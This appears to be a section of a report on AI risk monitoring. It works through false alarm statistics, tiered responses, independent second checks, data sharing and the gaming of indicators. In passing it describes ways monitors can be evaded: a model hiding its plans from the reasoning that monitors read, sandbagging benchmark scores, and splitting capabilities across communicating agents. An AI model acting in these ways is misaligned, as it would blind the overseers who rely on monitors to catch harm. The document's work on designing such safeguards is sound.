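A company could easily collect forty indicators for an AI system, which form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. If there is an alarm for each pair with a false alarm rate of 1%, the company should expect about 8 false alarms in each harmless period. Alarms for all the triples, at the same rate, would add about 99 more. These averages hold even if the alarms are correlated, though the false alarms would then tend to come in bursts.

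Because harm is rare, most alarms from a single monitor will be false, even if the monitor is accurate. If harm threatens in one period in 1,000, a monitor that detects 90% of threats and has a 1% false alarm rate will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 periods, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

The company could raise the threshold for each alarm until the false alarm rate for all of them together is about 1%, but the alarms would then miss more dangers. The table shows how quickly this happens. It assumes that the readings are normally distributed, that the alarms are independent and that each danger affects only one combination. It also assumes that a danger shifts that combination's reading by 3.6 standard deviations, which is enough for the alarm to detect it 90% of the time when the company watches only that combination.

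| Combinations watched | False alarm rate for each | Harmful periods detected | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 77% | 7% |
| 780 (all pairs) | 0.0013% | 27% | 3% |
| 10,660 (all pairs and triples) | 0.00009% | 12% | 1% |

Watching five combinations lowers detection somewhat, while watching every pair makes the monitor miss almost three-quarters of the harmful periods. The company would also struggle to set such strict limits, because a false alarm rate of 0.0013% means one false alarm in 78,000 periods, or one in more than 200 years of daily readings on average.

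### Few combinations and tiered responses

The table supports choosing a few combinations to monitor in advance, preferably ones with a known route to harm. One example is a system that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. An analyst could find others by changing two inputs at a time in a Bayesian network and seeing which pairs raise the expected damage most. A short list will miss combinations that nobody expected, so a general measure of unusual readings, such as T², can still run in the background to help researchers find new candidates, without alerting on-call staff.

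Tiered responses make the remaining false alarms less disruptive. The first alarm might only trigger more detailed record-keeping, a second might trigger a pause of one tool, and only a confirmed alarm would trigger a shutdown of the whole system. For cases less clear-cut than the medication example, Banerjee and Raju likewise suggest a minor, reversible step such as extra logging.

A second check before the most disruptive response can prevent most false alarms from triggering it. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently, it would confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the confirmed alarms would be right. However, requiring both checks would miss 19 of the 100 harmful periods, while the first check alone would miss 10.

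This calculation fails if both checks make the same mistakes. For example, two monitors that read the same written reasoning may both miss a model that leaves its plans out of that reasoning. A better second check would use different evidence, such as records of network traffic.

The second check also takes time, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face can spread within hours. If confirmation may take that long, the first alarm should also trigger a temporary restriction, such as cutting off internet access. Staff can lift the restriction if the alarm was false.

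### Scarce events and private data

Setting these trade-offs well requires knowing how often a monitor misses real harm. Measuring a detection rate of about 90% to within six percentage points takes around 100 harmful periods. If such periods occur on one day in 1,000, a single company would need more than 270 years to observe that many. A thousand companies with similar systems could do it in about 100 days if they shared their records.

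Banerjee and Raju point out that AI incident databases rely heavily on voluntary submissions and public reports. Cases linked to the United States are well represented, but harms in many poorer countries are less visible. Banerjee and Raju propose that CENTRY automatically log possible risks and the observations that triggered each alarm.

Such entries would remain provisional until someone had reviewed supporting evidence, because a monitor that learned from its own unconfirmed explanations could become more confident without becoming more accurate. Staged faults and simulated attacks can supply more examples, but they show only how well a monitor detects the dangers its testers thought of.

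Developers also hold much of the necessary data. CENTRY needs a continuous record of what a system receives and does, and the power to change its data, computing resources or model. Prediction-powered monitoring needs a random sample of real answers, which may contain customers' secrets. Outsiders can more easily use Murray and colleagues' cyber models, because anyone with access to the AI model can run the benchmarks. But the developer may still have the best information about how many criminals are trying to misuse the AI model.

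A regulator may not need all the raw records. It could require developers to report how many periods they monitored, how many alarms went off and how many of those they confirmed, and have an independent auditor check a random sample of the periods. The sample should include periods without an alarm so that the auditor can find harm the monitor missed.

### Gaming of indicators

An indicator can become less reliable once a company's plans depend on it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. Whether a joint measure is harder to manipulate than a single one depends on how many independent sources of information it has.

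In the cyber models, the same benchmark scores influence all four factors, so using several factors provides little protection against misleading scores. A developer could lower the scores by giving the model too little time or poor tools during the tests, and a model could lower them by sandbagging. In the invented ransomware example, artificially low scores could reduce the estimated damage from $401 million to $101 million without making the model less dangerous.

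Prediction-powered monitoring is better protected against a company training its model to score well with the AI judge, because random human checks will reveal the growing gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth. But the company could still lower the average error rate by adding easy work. If a model fails in 10% of 1,000 difficult tasks, adding 1,000 easy tasks in which it never fails lowers its overall error rate to 5%, although the difficult tasks are as risky as before. Separate error limits for different kinds of task would prevent this.

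Indicators can also become unreliable without any intent to deceive. CENTRY keeps updating the probabilities it assigns to a system's behaviour, so a gradual change for the worse may come to look normal. In the medication example, a confident reply without a source is surprising because the monitor gives it a probability of only 4%. If such replies slowly became more common and that probability rose above 8.2%, the surprise would fall below the limit of 2.5. The estimates of component risk might still reveal the problem, but they also depend on what the monitor has learned. Comparing the system with a fixed record of its early behaviour would make slow changes easier to see.

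A company could evade a rule against combining certain capabilities by splitting them between agents. For example, if a rule forbids giving one agent access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, the company could divide these between two agents that exchange messages. Each agent would pass the check, but together they could leak data just as a single agent could. The rule therefore has to cover every group of agents that can communicate.

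Keeping the details of a monitor secret makes it harder to game, but also makes commitments harder to enforce, since outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept to a limit they don't know. One compromise is to publish the indicators, the rules for combining them and the thresholds, but let outside testers choose the test problems and the samples for human checking without telling the developer in advance.
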